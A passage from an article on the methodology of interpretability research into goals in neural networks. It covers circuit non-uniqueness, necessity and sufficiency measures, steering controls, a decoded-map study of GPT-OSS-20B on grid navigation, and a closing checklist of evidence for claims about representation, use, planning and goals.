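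Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components it had. Two randomly chosen settings led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Circuit size explains part of this, since a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, disagreement fell to 27 percent.

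The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues relied mainly on one extraction method, and their circuits kept most of the model's accuracy. In the maze network, a different team choosing cheese-tracking channels by eye might have listed nine, or fifteen. The difference would matter only if the two lists led to different predictions about the mouse.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

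Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their findings, that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly proposes judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. It points out that biologists and neuroscientists rarely expect a mechanism to have one correct level of description.

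This is convincing when the explanations are compatible. A description of the Sokoban network in terms of path channels and one in terms of individual weights can both be right. But Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations at the same level that contradict each other, so accepting explanations at different levels does not solve the problem they raise.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of when the contradictions matter. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If researchers set B to zero, the output still equals X, and the same is true if they set only A to zero. Three circuits therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together.

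Any of the three circuits predicts the output, but someone who wants to switch the output off and believes the circuit is A alone will disable A and fail, because B still works. Intervening on one node at a time shows which circuit is correct. When X is 1 and A is set to 0, the system outputs 1, whereas the circuit with A alone outputs 0. The corresponding test on B rules out the circuit with B alone, so only the circuit with both nodes remains, which a preference for the smallest circuit would have discarded.

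The pragmatic reply therefore holds as long as the competing explanations give the same answers for every intended use, much as an ambiguous reward is harmless if every candidate reward gives the same answer. Researchers who study goals usually want to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations or after an edit, and these are the cases where explanations that fit the same tests are most likely to give different predictions.

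### What an account leaves out

Two scores, set out by Barez and colleagues in their survey, help to measure completeness. Let M be a measure of performance, such as how often the mouse reaches the cheese. For a chosen part of the network,

necessity = 1 − M(network without the part) / M(whole network),

sufficiency = M(part alone) / M(whole network).

"Without the part" means that researchers replace its activations with reference values, such as those from other inputs, and "part alone" means that they replace everything else. A part can score 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. In the example with two copies of X, if M is how often the output is 1 when X is 1, node A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the output required both nodes to be 1, A would have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. According to the survey, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation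 in a behaviour, and few are at once small, necessary and sufficient.

For the eleven cheese-tracking channels, sufficiency for the mouse's whole behaviour is the wrong standard, because the mouse also needs to know where the walls are. A better question is how much of the cheese's influence passes through these channels. Suppose the probability of turning towards the cheese is 0.80 with cheese in the maze and 0.10 without it. Researchers could run the network without cheese, copy in the eleven channels from the run with cheese, and compute

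recovery = (P_patched − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

If the patched probability is 0.45, the channels recover half of the effect. The opposite test, removing the cheese from only these channels, is also needed, because the eleven could recover the whole effect and still be unnecessary if other channels carry a complete copy of the same information. Such a copy is possible, given that real cheese attracted the mouse more than any edit did.

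An average score can hide where an explanation fails. An account that explains 70 percent of the variation in every kind of maze can have the same average as one that works perfectly in 70 percent of mazes and fails in the rest. The difference matters especially if the failures are all in mazes unlike those used in training. It is therefore useful to report the share of inputs on which the identified part has a meaningful effect and to describe the remaining inputs.

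The test must also run only what the explanation includes. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even connections that the circuit leaves out. Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all conditions and found accuracy between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model, when they kept every outgoing connection, but between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the common connections.

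### Why successful steering is not enough

Suppose a system's output is 1 if either of two nodes, A and C, is 1. A copies the input, and C is always 0. Setting C to 1 forces the output to 1, yet C plays no part in how the system normally works. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over real cases of this kind, in which critics warned that some interventions may activate dormant pathways. Defenders replied that the method still lets researchers predict and control the model. That is a good defence of the claim that an edit works, but it does not support a claim about how the unedited network makes its decisions.

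A related mistake is to assume that part of a network carries specific information because removing it harms performance. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

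In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step. For example, the answer to one question is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and the intermediate step is Simba. Copying twelve neurons from a question about the film's main character made the model prefer Simba. Similar edits worked for 28 of 32 questions across three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. A few neurons were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

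Copying the same neurons' activations from an unrelated question also typically reduced the preference for the right answer by 85 to 92 percent, so much of the effect came from disruption rather than from the matching content. Any steering experiment with only two possible outcomes needs this control.

### Other seeds, other training and other designs

An explanation can fail to generalize to other inputs. Yavuz's groups of neurons still worked when the question was reworded, but had much weaker effects on other questions. An explanation that holds across inputs may still not hold for other networks.

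Channel 55 in one network doesn't correspond to channel 55 in a network trained from a different random seed, so researchers have to compare what channels do. All four additional Sokoban networks had kernels that extend paths. This is encouraging, but four networks give only a rough estimate of how often training produces such kernels. If only 47 percent of training runs produced them, all four networks would still have them about 5 percent of the time.

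Subtracting the cheese vector worked in nearly all the maze networks, although the cheese positions used in training differed between them. This suggests that the same layer usually carries removable information about the cheese, but it does not show that those networks have eleven cheese-tracking channels or that their later layers use the information in the same way.

The five Sokoban networks all have the DRC architecture. The residual network that Guez and colleagues trained has no memory, so path channels that store a plan between moves can't explain its success at the game.

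The copying circuits stayed interchangeable as the Pythia models grew, but the share of a circuit's connections common to all conditions fell from 74 to 27 percent. Pooling models of different sizes can create false patterns. In the data from Makou and colleagues, the share of common connections and the size of the circuit correlated at 0.96 across all models, but at an average of 0.01 within a single model.

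### Judging a language model by its own map

Arghal and colleagues studied goals in a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text, with a symbol for each square, and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in writing before each move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops.

The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a key with no door to open did. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. For other wrong moves, it is hard to tell from behaviour whether the model pursued the goal weakly or understood the grid poorly.

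To separate the two, the researchers decoded the model's apparent representation of the grid. They took activations from a middle layer at the end of the prompt, before the model generated any reasoning, and combined them with the coordinates of one square. A small neural network used these inputs to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

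The maps were right for about 70 percent of squares. They were most accurate for the things that matter most for the task, and marked between 83 and 99 percent of goal squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. But they also marked neighbouring squares as the goal, and they were inaccurate for walls. The single most probable square was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids.

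They then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. The last column of the table gives the share of moves that were wrong in the true grid but optimal on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves optimal in the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Apparent errors that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
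| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the model's failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. On this reading, more than half of the apparent errors were reasonable moves given that picture.

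The table gives reasons to doubt that reading. Some of the model's wrong moves are correct on the decoded maps, but many of its correct moves are wrong on them. Overall, its moves fit the true grid better than the maps that supposedly represent its beliefs. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 percent were right in the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The model evidently acts on information that the map lacks. It may get this information while reasoning, since it can still consult the text of the grid. After the reasoning, the decoded maps were less accurate, but the next move was easier to decode.

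Some of the model's errors would also fit a wrong map by chance. If the goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so many errors would count as optimal moves even on a map from an unrelated grid. Scoring the errors against such maps would show how much of the 57.9 percent is due to chance.

The accuracy of the maps also needs a baseline, but Arghal and colleagues do not report results for map probes trained on the raw text or on an untrained model. In an 11×11 grid whose outer ring is all wall, a probe can classify 40 of the 121 squares from their coordinates alone. The neural probe may also compute some of the other squares itself rather than decode them from the model.

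The probes also don't show that the model uses the map. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, which should have changed the model's move. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing all layers at once could redirect the model, but replacing every layer's activations at the text of the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. Even if the model were shown to use a perfect map, this would not be enough to identify its goal, because a model trying to avoid the goal square would also need to represent that square's location.

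### A checklist

The table lists four claims that researchers make about networks like these. For each claim, researchers should specify the range of inputs and networks it covers, estimate what it leaves unexplained, and show that it still holds under reasonable changes to the analysis.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The network **represents** a fact | A simple probe reads the fact on new inputs, and does much better than probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. For facts that are plain in the input, activations follow the fact when nothing else changes. | The probe works out the fact itself, or reads something that happens to occur together with it. |
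| The network **uses** the fact | Activations from an input where the fact differs change behaviour in the predicted direction. Activations from an input where the fact is the same do not, and neither do edits to equally influential control activations. | The edit merely disrupts the network or activates a dormant pathway. A negative result may mean only that other parts hold a copy. |
| The network **plans** | Future actions are readable in advance, and editing them changes what the agent does. The network drops a planned route when a distant change makes it useless, and keeps it otherwise. | A rule of thumb produces the same moves, or the supposed plan records a decision without any evaluation of its consequences. |
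| The network **has this goal** | In distinguishing levels, the moves serve this outcome better than the listed rivals, including when the route changes. Separate tests exclude lack of ability and mistaken beliefs. | A rival goal that nobody tested predicts the same moves, or the goal guides behaviour only in situations similar to training. |
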